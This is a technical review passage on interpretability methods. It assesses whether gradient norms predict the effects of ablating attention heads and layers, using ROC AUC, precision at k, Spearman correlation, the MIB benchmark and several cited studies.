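ROC AUC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen functional head above a randomly chosen inert one. Three functional and five inert heads make 15 pairs. Heads 1 and 2 each rank above all five inert heads, which gives 10 correct pairs. Head 6 ranks above only heads 7 and 8, which adds 2. The ROC AUC is therefore 12/15, or 0.80. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random order averages 0.5, and a tie counts as half a correct pair.

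AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of functional heads above a cut-off (the true-positive rate) against the share of inert heads above it (the false-positive rate) as the cut-off moves down the ranked list. Here the curve climbs to 2/3 before any inert head appears, stays there until three of the five inert heads have appeared, and then rises to 1. The area is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80, the same value as counting pairs gives.

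The threshold can change this result a lot, even with the same gradients and ablations. At 0.50, only heads 1 and 2 count as functional, and the ROC AUC is 1.00. At 0.10, head 8 also counts as functional, and only 9 of 16 pairs are in the right order, so the ROC AUC is 0.56.

In the sorting models that Ye studied, a similar choice changed the counts but not the overall pattern. Across ten training runs, Ye counted the attention heads whose gradient and ablation rankings disagreed. Raising the cut-off for disagreement from 4 to 8 reduced the number of heads that mattered more than their gradients suggested from 49 to 21, and the number that mattered less from 44 to 27. At every cut-off, the last layer had more underrated heads than any other layer and no overrated ones.

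### Rare functional components and precision at k

When functional components are rare, ROC AUC can be high even if most of the components a score flags are inert. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 heads are functional, and a cut-off catches 9 of them at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The cut-off also flags about 50 of the 990 inert heads, so only 15 percent of the 59 flagged heads are functional. The ROC curve that joins this point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines still has an area of about 0.92.

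Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked components that are functional. In the eight-head example, precision at 3 is 2/3. If the 10 functional heads in the 1,000-head model take ranks 11 to 20, each outranks 980 of the 990 inert heads. The ROC AUC is then 0.99, but precision at 10 is zero.

Which figure matters depends on how the researcher will use the list. If they run a real ablation on every listed head, a list of 59 still avoids 94 percent of the ablations, and the 50 false positives do little harm. If they use the list itself as the circuit, most of the heads in it don't belong there.

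Precision also depends on what counts as a hit. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) ranked heads by how many directions their outputs spread over, summed across training, a measure that requires no gradients. A top-ranked head counted as a hit if its attention matched one of six known patterns, such as attending to the previous token. Precision at 10 was 100 percent in three models of 124 to 410 million parameters, and precision at 30 was 90 to 93 percent.

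Xu then ablated the top six heads of the smallest of these models on a copying task. Accuracy fell from 16.1 to 0.85 percent, compared with 10.6 percent after a matched random removal. Ablating three of the heads individually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points each, and ablating any one of the other three lowered it by at most one point. So precision at 6 was 100 percent when counting heads with a recognisable pattern, but only 50 percent when counting heads that mattered to the task when ablated alone.

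A related measure is the number of components that two top-k lists share. When Kim rescaled a model's weights without changing its function, a median of one of the top three heads by gradient norm remained in the top three, while the top three by ablation stayed the same.

### Spearman correlation

Spearman correlation needs no threshold. It ranks the components once by score and once by ablation effect, and measures how closely the two rankings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). Without ties, the formula is

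ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of components and d is the difference between a component's two ranks. In the eight-head example, the ablation ranks of heads 1 to 8 are 2, 1, 5, 6, 7, 3, 8 and 4. The squared differences sum to 40, so ρ = 1 − 240/504, or 0.52.

Spearman correlation weights every rank equally, so the order of the inert heads strongly affects it. Suppose the effect of ablating head 8 is 0.01 instead of 0.12 in a second run on different prompts. The squared differences then sum to 14 and ρ rises to 0.83, although the three heads that matter are unchanged. The ROC AUC at a threshold of 0.20 stays at 0.80. In a large model where most ablation effects are close to zero, Spearman correlation can largely reflect noise in the order of those effects.

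### Three quantities that share the name AUC

"Gradient-norm AUC" has no standard definition. It could mean the ROC AUC of gradient norms against ablation labels, or the area under an accuracy curve drawn by removing or restoring heads in order of their gradient norms. Both of these grade the gradient norm as a score. The term could also mean the gradient norm summed over training (the area under a plot of the norm against the training step), which is itself a score that needs grading.

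Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, tested the summed norm on whole layers. They added up the norm of each layer's weight gradient over all training steps and divided by the total for all layers:

share of layer i = sum over t of ‖∂L_t/∂W_i‖ / sum over all layers j and steps t of ‖∂L_t/∂W_j‖

After training, Ahmad and colleagues bypassed each layer in turn and measured the damage. The Spearman correlation between a layer's share and the damage from bypassing it was 0.62 for a 16-layer language model with about 1.2 billion parameters, 0.83 for the image classifier ResNet-50, and 0.99 for a language model with extra training losses attached to its intermediate layers. They discount the last figure because the extra losses directly favour the early layers.

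The correlation of 0.62 is weaker evidence than it looks. With 16 layers, the usual approximation for sampling error puts the true correlation between about 0.2 and 0.85. The summed norms also fell steadily with depth, so ranking earlier layers higher would have done equally well.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether a small gradient makes a layer unimportant. They rescaled the gradients during training so that every layer had the same norm, and the late layers became even less important. Then they reused each of the last four layers of an eight-layer model several times in a row, which gives gradients more routes back to those layers. Those layers' gradients and importance both rose. They conclude that the gradient norm is a proxy for the number of these routes, which they think shapes importance.

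### Restoring heads in order of a gradient-derived norm

In *Reversed Attention*, Katz and Wolf (2024) used the area under an accuracy curve to test a gradient-based ranking of attention heads. A head's attention pattern has one weight for each pair of query and key positions. The backward pass through the head produces a matrix of the same shape, containing the gradient of the loss with respect to each query-key match. Katz and Wolf call this matrix Reversed Attention and rank heads by its norm.

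For a single query, the entry for token i is, up to a constant,

r_i = A_i × (e_i − sum over k of A_k e_k)

where A_i is the attention weight on token i and e_i is the rate at which the loss changes as the head takes in more of that token's value vector. Suppose the head attends equally to two tokens with e = (1, −1). The entries are 0.5 and −0.5. If it puts 99 percent of its attention on the first token, they shrink to about 0.02 and −0.02, so the norm is 25 times smaller. The softmax saturation that AtP* corrects for therefore affects this score too.

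Katz and Wolf set every attention head to zero, then restored the heads from highest norm to lowest and plotted the model's accuracy against the percentage restored. A good ranking restores accuracy early and gives a large area under the curve. In a negative test, they restored the heads in reverse order, where a good ranking should give a small area. They used four models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and 21 simple tasks, such as turning a verb into the past tense. For each task, they computed the ranking from 25 examples and tested it on held-out examples.

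The main comparison was causal mediation, which intervenes on each head in turn and ranks the heads by the effect. On the past-tense task with five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL gave these areas:

| Order in which heads return | Area under accuracy curve |
|---|---|
| Causal mediation, setting each head to zero | 0.68 |
| Reversed Attention norm, highest first | 0.65 |
| Last layer to first | 0.49 |
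| Random | 0.34 |
| Causal mediation, using average outputs | 0.27 |
| Norm of the ordinary attention pattern | 0.19 |
| Reversed Attention norm, lowest first | 0.05 |

Unlike ROC AUC, the area under an ablation curve does not have a chance level of 0.5. Its maximum depends on the intact model's accuracy, and its chance level depends on how quickly restoring random heads recovers that accuracy. Restoring heads from the last layer to the first uses no information about the task, but its area was 0.15 higher than that of a random order, so it is the more demanding baseline.

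Reversed Attention ranked first on most in-context tasks when the prompt contained five or ten worked examples. Causal mediation did better when the prompt had few or no examples and the models often failed the task. On GPT-2 XL, causal mediation takes 1,200 forward passes per example, while Reversed Attention takes one forward and one backward pass.

Some of the wins are small, such as 0.42 against 0.40 for naming capital cities, and the reference method, causal mediation, was unstable. When the task was to pick out the adjective among three words, its area went from 0.63 with one worked example to 0.15 with five and 0.40 with ten, while Reversed Attention's stayed between 0.30 and 0.36. Katz and Wolf acknowledge that other gradient methods, which they did not test, might match or beat theirs.

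The same kind of curve can run in the other direction, with accuracy falling as heads are removed. If the method rescores the remaining heads after each removal, as Guo and Sheridan do, the area under the curve measures the whole procedure, not any single ranking.

### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* also uses areas under curves, but replaces accuracy with faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit recovers:

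f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit of the original prompt's answer minus the logit of the altered prompt's answer. Components outside the circuit take their values from the altered prompt, so in the empty circuit every component does. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, then f = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75.

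The benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them, and calculates two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and 0 is best. If a circuit leaves out the negative name movers and reaches a logit difference of 6, f = 1.25, which raises its CPR but adds to its CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding components that help the model perform the task, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including parts that work against the right answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) therefore ranks connections by the absolute value of their scores when computing CMD, so that strongly harmful ones also enter the circuit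 early.

The benchmark has four tasks and four language models, plus a fifth model trained to contain a known circuit. The known circuit provides labels that don't depend on an ablation threshold, which makes it possible to compute a ROC AUC over edges. The table shows some of the results. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Method | ROC AUC, known circuit | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, harder ARC questions, Llama-3.1 |
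|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching on whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG-inputs has the best average CMD, though plain EAP beats it on the harder science questions. Neither comes first on the known circuit, so the best method depends on the measure. Patching each edge, the exact test that EAP approximates, did worse than random on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests two possible reasons. The patching runs used fewer examples because they were slow, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

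Attribution patching on whole components did badly partly because of how the benchmark measures size. Including a head counts as including all its outgoing connections, so these circuits reach the size limit quickly, and their high CMD does not prove that the method ranked the heads badly. The benchmark also doesn't test the gradient norm alone as a baseline, so its results support scores that multiply the gradient by a change in activation but are not evidence about norms alone.

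By September 2026, a method that learns its ranking led the leaderboard. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives each component an adjustable score. Each training step draws a random circuit size k, blends the lower-scoring components towards their values on the altered prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. The method still relies on gradients. In expectation, one step of plain gradient descent gives the same scores as a version of integrated gradients, up to a constant shift, and further steps refine them.

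Their method averaged 5.6 on the leaderboard's hidden test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so these circuits produced a much larger logit difference than the model. Average f exceeds 1 by 4.6, so the same circuits would have a CMD of at least 4.6, far worse than a random order's 0.7. The method succeeded at finding components that promote the right answer, but its circuits do not reproduce the model's behaviour.

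Arora and colleagues describe two flaws in CPR. Logit differences have no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. Large circuits also dominate the area, since sizes between 50 and 100 percent account for half of it. A random order scores about 0.25 because f rises from 0 to 1 over that range.

They therefore add a measure called compactness, which counts how often the circuit favors the right answer and gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in circuit size. Circuits of up to 10 percent of the model make up two-thirds of this score but only a tenth of CPR. On compactness, their method scores higher than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly lower for others, so the two methods are much closer than they appear on the leaderboard. Spearman correlations showed that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with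 the learned ranking about MLP layers but not about attention heads.

Another gradient method, RelP, changes how gradients pass through the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) grades it by CMD, so its results are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's CPR scores.

### Changing the metric and the labels

The choice of behaviour metric can reverse a comparison between methods. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used ROC AUC to measure how well three methods recovered the edges of published circuits. These included ACDC, which tests edges by patching and discards those with little effect, and a gradient-based head importance score. On the IOI task, with Kullback-Leibler divergence as the metric, ACDC had an AUC of 0.87 and the gradient method 0.79. With a task-specific loss, ACDC fell to 0.59 and the gradient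 method rose to 0.84.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes two ways of running a circuit during the test. The stricter one passes normal activations along the circuit's chosen edges only. The other passes them along every edge that leaves a component with at least one chosen edge, so information can also travel through edges the method never selected. Accuracy under the second procedure is therefore not evidence that the chosen edges are enough.

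Labels from single ablations can also be wrong. Xu trained a small model to recall a code word from earlier in the text and identified four heads in its first layer. Removing all four lowered accuracy from 84.3 to 15.1 percent, while removing four other first-layer heads had no effect. Removing the identified heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 points. With a threshold of 10 points, only one of them counts as functional, so a score that ranked all four at the top would have a precision at 4 of 25 percent. The same problem can push ROC AUC below 0.5 for backup heads, which have little effect until other heads are removed.

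Measurement error in the ablation effects also limits how well even a perfect score can do. Suppose a researcher ablates every head twice, on two separate sets of prompts, and the two sets of effects have a correlation of 0.64. If the errors are independent and equally large, a score that matched the true effects exactly would have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with either set. The square-root formula is exact for Pearson correlation and approximate for Spearman. A gradient score that has a correlation of 0.75 with either set is therefore close to the limit.

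A predictor's score can also rise with the number of ablations it learns from. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, trained a model to predict the damage from ablations it had not seen. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual damage averaged 0.63 over 30 runs when the model learned from 4 ablations of pairs of components, and 0.88 when it learned from 56. Weight size, gradient-based importance and single ablations could all identify the critical units in a network built with known ones, so that kind of test was too easy to separate the methods.

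## Gradient size tested against ablation

Ye checked gradient norms against the results of ablating every component in transformers small enough to make this easy. Each model had 20 components, with four attention heads and one MLP layer in each of its four layers. The models learned either to reverse or to sort a list of numbers. Training lists held three to seven numbers between 1 and 99, and test lists held eight to eleven. An answer counted as correct only if every number in it was right.

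For each trained model, Ye chose a test length at which the model got between 20 and 75 percent of lists right, because below that range the model has little ability left to remove, and above it single ablations barely change the score. One reversal model never scored within the range, which left nine training runs for reversal and ten for sorting, each from different random starting weights.

### Reversal against sorting

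Each component's score was the norm of its weight gradient, and its ablation effect was the fall in accuracy. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

| Task | Mean ablation, average | Zero ablation, average | Mean ablation, lowest run | Mean ablation, highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Sorting | 0.27 | 0.34 | −0.18 | 0.64 |

The average for sorting is well below the average for reversal. Mean and zero ablation give similar figures, so the replacement value probably does not explain the gap between the tasks.

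The single run at −0.18 is weaker evidence, though Ye describes its gradients as "actively inversely predictive" of importance. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 20 items vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a score with no relation to importance could easily produce −0.18. The spread across all ten sorting runs, 0.24, is also about what chance would produce if every run had the same underlying correlation of 0.27.

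The 0.72 for reversal may also overstate how well gradient size predicts ablation effects, because the 20 components mix heads with MLP layers. If both rankings put the four MLP layers above the 16 heads and were otherwise unrelated, the correlation would still average 0.48. Ye gives no correlation for heads alone, so it is hard to know how well gradient size ranks the heads against each other.

### Heroes and bloats

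Ye calls a component a "Hidden Hero" if it ranks at least six places higher by ablation than by gradient, and a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places lower. Across the ten sorting runs, 31 heads were heroes and 35 were bloats. The second layer contained 21 of the bloats, and the last layer contained 17 of the heroes.

The gradient sizes in each layer fit this pattern. The average norms for sorting were 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052 from first layer to last, so a head in the last layer would rank low almost regardless of what it computed.

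Ye also reports that particular heads kept their role from run to run. Head 3 of the last layer was a hero in seven of the ten runs, which Ye takes as a sign of real circuit roles. The layer pattern is solid, but this head pattern could easily be luck. The four heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so a head's number carries no meaning. Across the runs, 17 of the 40 last-layer heads were heroes. If they fell at random among the four numbers, at least one number would be a hero in seven or more runs in about a quarter of such experiments.

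To check that the labels meant something, Ye ablated the top two components of each class and measured the fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Ablated components | Reversal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top two heroes | 36.4 | 13.9 |
| Top two bloats | 10.1 | 25.4 |

On the sorting task, where the gradient ranking did badly, removing the supposedly unimportant bloats did nearly twice as much damage as removing the supposedly essential heroes. The results for bloats vary so much between runs (a standard deviation of 23.2 points) that the difference could be chance, but they don't support the claim that bloats have little effect. The abstract's figure of 36.4 points for the damage from removing heroes comes from the reversal task, where the gradient ranking mostly agreed with ablation.

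The labels are part of the problem, because they depend only on the difference between a component's gradient rank and its ablation rank. A component ranked first by gradient and seventh by ablation is labeled a bloat, although only six of the 20 components matter more. One ranked last by gradient and fourteenth by ablation is labeled a hero, although 13 matter more.

Single ablations understate the importance of the bloats. Because the definition of a functional component allows for backups, the sorting bloats are functional as a group, and their large gradients were a correct signal. The gradient norm fails on the heroes, since it ranked a head near the bottom of the list even though removing that head alone does damage.

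### The fourteenfold ratio

Ye infers that bloats back each other up from a finding that ablating them together does 14 times as much damage as the individual results predict. The ratio divides the average joint fall, 43.8 points, by the average fall from ablating one bloat, 3.1 points. But if the bloats did not interact, the joint fall would equal the sum of their separate falls, so it should be compared with that sum.

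Ye does not state how many bloats each joint ablation removed. If it removed every head labelled a bloat, an average of 3.5 per run, the predicted sum is about 10.9 points and the joint damage is about 4 times that. If it removed only two, the predicted sum is 6.2 points and the ratio is about 7. In the separate test on the top two bloats, the joint damage was 25.4 points against a predicted 6.2, a ratio of about 4. So the joint damage exceeds the prediction on average, by a factor of roughly 4 to 7.

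The runs behind this average differ widely. In one, ablating a single bloat lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and ablating the bloats together lowered it by 14, less than twice the single-bloat average. In another, ablating a single bloat raised accuracy slightly on average, but ablating them together lowered it from 73 percent to zero.

A ratio above 1 can also arise when the heads do not compensate for one another. Suppose the right number leads its nearest rival by 3 logits, and each of four heads adds 1 to that lead. Removing any one head leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays right. Removing all four puts the right number 1 logit behind, so the answer is wrong. The heads' contributions add up, but accuracy changes only when the lead is lost. Measuring the logit difference would help to separate this explanation from redundancy, but Ye measures only accuracy and offers redundancy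 as a hypothesis.

Ye also reports no comparison with random heads in the sorting study. According to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), which examines single-head ablations in GPT-2 small, a defensible causal claim needs an effect larger than that of matched controls, on held-out data and with a metric that has room to change. The sorting study's accuracy window meets the metric requirement. Matched controls matter here because each layer has only four heads, so removing two or three bloats from one layer takes out at least half of its heads, and removing any other two or three might have done as much harm.

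The same paper describes an easy coding mistake, which is to zero a head's slice of the attention layer's final output. The output matrix has already mixed the heads together by that point, so the slice contains a bit of all of them. Ye does not say where in the attention layer the replacement happens.

Finally, the models are tiny, with four layers of four heads each. Ye argues that gradients should work best on simple tasks and that larger models should therefore show a wider gap. This is a conjecture, and Ye leaves tests on GPT-2 and LLaMA to future work. The result could just as well be specific to small models, where each component is a large share of the whole.

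### Why early layers have larger gradients

The pattern of large early gradients is not peculiar to sorting. Ahmad and colleagues explain it by the residual stream. Block l adds its output to the stream:

x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)

On the backward pass, the gradient at the block's input is therefore the gradient at its output plus whatever comes back through the block itself. Applying this repeatedly from the top of the model down gives

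g_l = g_N + sum over k from l to N − 1 of J_kᵀ g_{k+1}

where g_l is the gradient of the loss at the input to block l, g_N is the gradient at the top of the stream, and J_k is the matrix of derivatives of block k. The first term arrives unchanged along the stream. Each later block adds another term, so early blocks collect more of them.

As a toy case, suppose the stream is a single number, the gradient at the top is 1, and each block adds half of the gradient it receives. The gradient is then 1.5 at the input to the last of three blocks, 2.25 at the input to the middle one and about 3.4 at the input to the first, although nothing in this example makes the first block's computation more useful.

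Ahmad and colleagues call the number of terms the gradient fan-in. Numbering the blocks from 1 to N, it is

fan-in of block l = (N − l) + 2

with one term for each later block, one for the direct path and one for the output layer. In a 16-layer model, it falls from 17 in the first block to 2 in the last. If every intermediate layer also has its own loss, the first block's fan-in rises to 137 while the last block's stays at 2, because each extra loss sends its own set of gradients back.

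The measured norms followed the counts. In the 16-layer language model, the average gradient norm fell roughly linearly with depth, and in the version with extra losses it fell quadratically. ResNet-50, which also has residual connections, had larger gradient norms in its early layers too.

The formula only partly fits Ye's sorting models. The four blocks have fan-ins of 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first should have 2.5 times the gradient of the last, and the measured ratio is 2.7. But the second layer has the largest norm, while the formula predicts that the first would. The formula counts terms but ignores their size and whether they cancel. It also describes the gradient in the residual stream, whereas a weight's gradient depends on the activation feeding into that weight too.

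So a gradient norm partly measures depth. This makes it a better predictor of ablation damage in the 16-layer language model, where removing an early layer tended to do more damage. It makes it a worse predictor in the sorting models, because the heads that matter more than their gradient norms would predict are concentrated at the end of the model.

Ahmad and colleagues also claim that fan-in shapes importance, relying mainly on their eight-layer model with repeated late layers. They ran the last four layers two, three, three and five times, which raised the fan-in of those layers from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 27, 33, 24 and 20. This put them above the first four layers, whose fan-in is 15 to 18, and they also became more important than the first four. But if removing a repeated layer bypasses all of its repeats, removing the last layer deletes five steps of computation instead of one, which alone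 would raise its measured importance.

### Deleting layers by their gradients

Ahmad and colleagues also deleted layers from the trained 16-layer model, choosing those with the smallest gradient norms summed over training. They compared this with deleting the layers whose outputs were most similar to their neighbours', the layers with the smallest sum of gradient times weight on a small sample of text, or the layers with the smallest weights.

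The table gives perplexity after deletion, averaged over three runs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The intact model has a perplexity of 17.9.

| Layers deleted | Smallest summed gradient norm | Most similar outputs | Smallest gradient × weight | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
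| 1 | 19.8 | 21.9 | 24.7 | 24.4 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 28.5 | 127.7 | 41.9 |
| 4 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 4,715 | 332 |
| 8 | 912 | 912 | 1,403 | 1,237 |

The summed norm was best or tied for best at every size. It even beat gradient times weight, which is a closer first-order estimate of the effect of deletion. One likely reason is that gradient times weight is computed on the finished model, where training has already driven the average gradients close to zero, while the summed norm uses gradients from every step of training.

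Because the norms fall with depth, deleting layers from the end might have done nearly as well, but Ahmad and colleagues did not include that rule. The table therefore doesn't show that the gradients add any information beyond a layer's position.

The 16-layer model also relied on the deleted layers. Its perplexity was 59.8 after losing four layers, while a 12-layer model that Ahmad and colleagues trained from scratch reached 18.8. Having four fewer layers would have made little difference if the model had been trained without them.

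### Size against structure in GPT-2 small

Finding the few heads behind one behaviour is harder than choosing layers to delete, and gradient size does worse at it. Zhang and colleagues compared spectral circuit analysis, which looks for directions that recur in the weight gradients across many prompts, with the edge-scoring method EAP and two EAP variants that use integrated gradients. They used six tasks on GPT-2 small, including IOI, subject-verb agreement, and completing a span of years with a later year.

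Each method ranked the model's 144 heads. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the top K heads with those heads' outputs on an altered prompt and measured how much of the original behaviour remained. The measure is 1 when no heads are replaced and 0 when all are, and it falls faster as K increases if the ranking is better.

Spectral circuit analysis performed about as well as the three EAP methods on all six tasks, and on four of them its curve fell faster than theirs within the first ten heads.

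To find out where the advantage of spectral circuit analysis came from, Zhang and colleagues made two simpler rankings from the same gradients. One used only their size, measured as the squared norm averaged over examples, and the other used only how consistent their direction was across examples. Ranking by size stayed close to a random order on all six tasks and never matched spectral circuit analysis. Ranking by consistency of direction did no better than random on four of them.

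Zhang and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in the structure that gradients share across examples, not in their magnitude. Their experiment supports the claim about magnitude better than the claim about shared structure. Their spectral score ignores the overall scale of a layer's gradients, while the size ranking keeps it, along with any bias towards early layers. The size ranking may therefore have failed only because it compared heads across layers. Seventeen of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit are in the last five of the model's 12 layers, where such a bias would lower their rank. Dividing each head's norm by the total for its layer would have tested this, but they did not run that baseline.

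Results on six further tasks were more mixed. Spectral circuit analysis matched the EAP methods on three. On the other three, it needed about 20 to 40 heads to bring the remaining behaviour down to 0.2, while the integrated-gradients variants needed 5 to 15. On two of the six tasks, both versions of subject-verb agreement, ranking by size levelled off at the same point as the better methods, with 25 to 35 percent of the behaviour remaining. That remainder probably comes from the MLP layers, since no ranking of heads could remove it.

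IOI has a published circuit to compare against. The top ten heads from spectral circuit analysis all belong to it, as do the top ten from EAP with integrated gradients. Over the full ranking, the average precision (the area under a plot of precision against the share of circuit heads found) was 0.69 for spectral circuit analysis and 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods. A random order would get about 0.18.

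The missing heads were mostly the earlier ones, which detect that a name occurs twice. Spectral circuit analysis gave the name movers, which are near the end of the circuit, an average rank of 2.3, compared with 6.3 for EAP with integrated gradients. Even with the layer's scale removed, the score therefore favoured late heads, whereas a plain norm would tend to favour early ones.

Results were less favourable in a repeat on Pythia-160M, where spectral circuit analysis performed comparably to the EAP methods on six of the 12 tasks. On two greater-than tasks, every method, including a random order, produced values well outside the range from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a small difference between the intact and fully altered model, which makes the ratio unstable. The accuracy window in the sorting study avoids the same problem.

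### Pruning with Greedy-Gnorm

The best results for plain gradient norms on trained language models come from pruning. Guo and Sheridan's Greedy-Gnorm removed attention heads from BERT and three related models, recomputing the norms after each deletion. Each model had its own classification task. The published parameter counts show how many heads were removed.

| Model | Task | Heads deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
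|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Sentiment of financial text | 117 of 144 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| ALBERT | Whether one sentence follows from another | 3 of 12 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa | Sentiment of tweets | 245 of 384 | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Identifying a language | 105 of 144 | 99.7% | 91.0% |

ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12 of its layers, so deleting one of its 12 heads removes that head from every layer.

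The main baseline ranked heads by attention entropy, the spread of a head's attention, on the assumption that heads with a narrower focus matter more. Greedy-Gnorm kept accuracy higher than this baseline on all four models, most clearly on BERT. Guo and Sheridan also ran Greedy-Gnorm backwards, deleting the highest-scoring heads first, and accuracy collapsed after modest pruning, so the score does carry information about which heads matter.

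It is less clear how much information gradient size gives about a head's importance. Attention entropy is a weak baseline, since it ignores what a head writes to the residual stream and whether anything later uses it. On RoBERTa, deleting a modest number of random heads sometimes raised accuracy, so many rankings could look good on that model. The results also look better as accuracy than as error rates. BERT's error rate rose from 3.2 to 9.9 percent, and XLM-RoBERTa's rose from 0.3 to 9.0 percent.

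### Stable rankings that fail the test

Researchers sometimes judge a score by whether it gives the same ranking on different samples of text, which takes much less computation than ablation. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this stability is a sign of accuracy. They scored single rows of a model's weight matrices, each of which produces one number in a layer's output. LLaMA-3.1 8B has about 1.4 million of these rows.

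Eswar and colleagues compared seven ways of ranking the rows in five open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Two of these, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), use gradients or something close to them. LRP works backwards from the output, dividing its value among the inputs of each layer. For each ranking, they zeroed the lowest-ranked 30 percent of rows and measured the perplexity. A good ranking should put rows there that can be zeroed without harm.

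The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Stability is the Spearman correlation between the ranking from 8 text samples and the one from 128.

| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity after zeroing the bottom 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size × input size (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP, average rank | 0.945 | 66 |
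| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings performed worst. Zeroing the rows they ranked least important destroyed the model, judged against the perplexity of about 128,000 that uniform guessing among LLaMA-3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give. On two of the five models, Wanda was worse than uninformative, because zeroing its highest-ranked rows did less harm than zeroing its lowest-ranked ones.

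A score can be stable without being accurate. The size of a row's weights does not depend on the text, and its average activation changes little between samples, while a gradient varies more because it depends on what the model is predicting. Repeated sampling reduces random error but does not correct a score that measures the wrong thing. For example, the layer pattern in Ye's gradients held up across runs and cut-offs but misplaced heads in the last layer.

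Even the better rankings performed poorly in absolute terms. Zeroing the 30 percent of rows that the combined ranking listed as safest to remove cut LLaMA-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight standard tests from 0.67 to 0.39, compared with about 0.28 for a destroyed model.

Depth explains much of the improvement here too. Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows in each layer, matching the number each method had chosen there. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, perplexity was 1,301, compared with 762,286 for rows drawn at random from the whole model and 98 for the rows integrated gradients picked. Most of the gain came from choosing the right layers, and the rest came from choosing the right rows within them. With the layer counts from LRP, random rows gave 459, better than the 830 from LRP's own choices. On this model, LRP was good at choosing layers, but its choices within a layer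 were worse than random.

The results differed when the target was a single behaviour. Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests, using the difference between its responses to matched harmful and harmless prompts. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, zeroing the 2 percent of rows that LRP selected for requests about crime produced refusals 93 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer. On medical requests, with 10 percent of rows zeroed, the refusal rate was 77 percent for LRP's rows and under 1 percent for random rows, but zeroing that many rows also ruined the model's general abilities.

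Each test used the settings that worked best for the selected rows, even for the random rows. This favours the selected rows a little, but too little to explain the gaps. Average activation, the second most stable ranking in the table, lowered the refusal rate for hateful requests from 49 to 12 percent when it should have raised it.

Like the MIB benchmark, this audit does not include a bare gradient norm, so it is little guide to gradient size alone.

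### When gradient size predicts ablation

Gradient size predicted ablation best when the importance of components happened to fall with depth, as it did for layers in the 16-layer language model. Its bias towards early layers improves the ranking in that case, but worsens it when the important heads are in late layers, as in the sorting models and probably in the IOI circuit. A researcher can check for this by comparing the gradient ranking with one based on layer number alone, and by testing whether the gradient still predicts ablation among components in the same layer. Ye, Ahmad and colleagues, and Guo and Sheridan report neither check.

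How well gradient norms work also depends on the purpose of the ranking. They did reasonably well at finding parts that a model can lose with a moderate drop in performance, such as late layers or spare heads in a classifier. Errors matter little there, because many different sets of components would be acceptable choices. Similar scores performed close to chance at finding the heads behind a specific behaviour in GPT-2 small, where only a few heads matter. The methods that succeeded at this either multiplied the gradient by a change in activation, as EAP does, or discarded the gradient's scale and used its structure.

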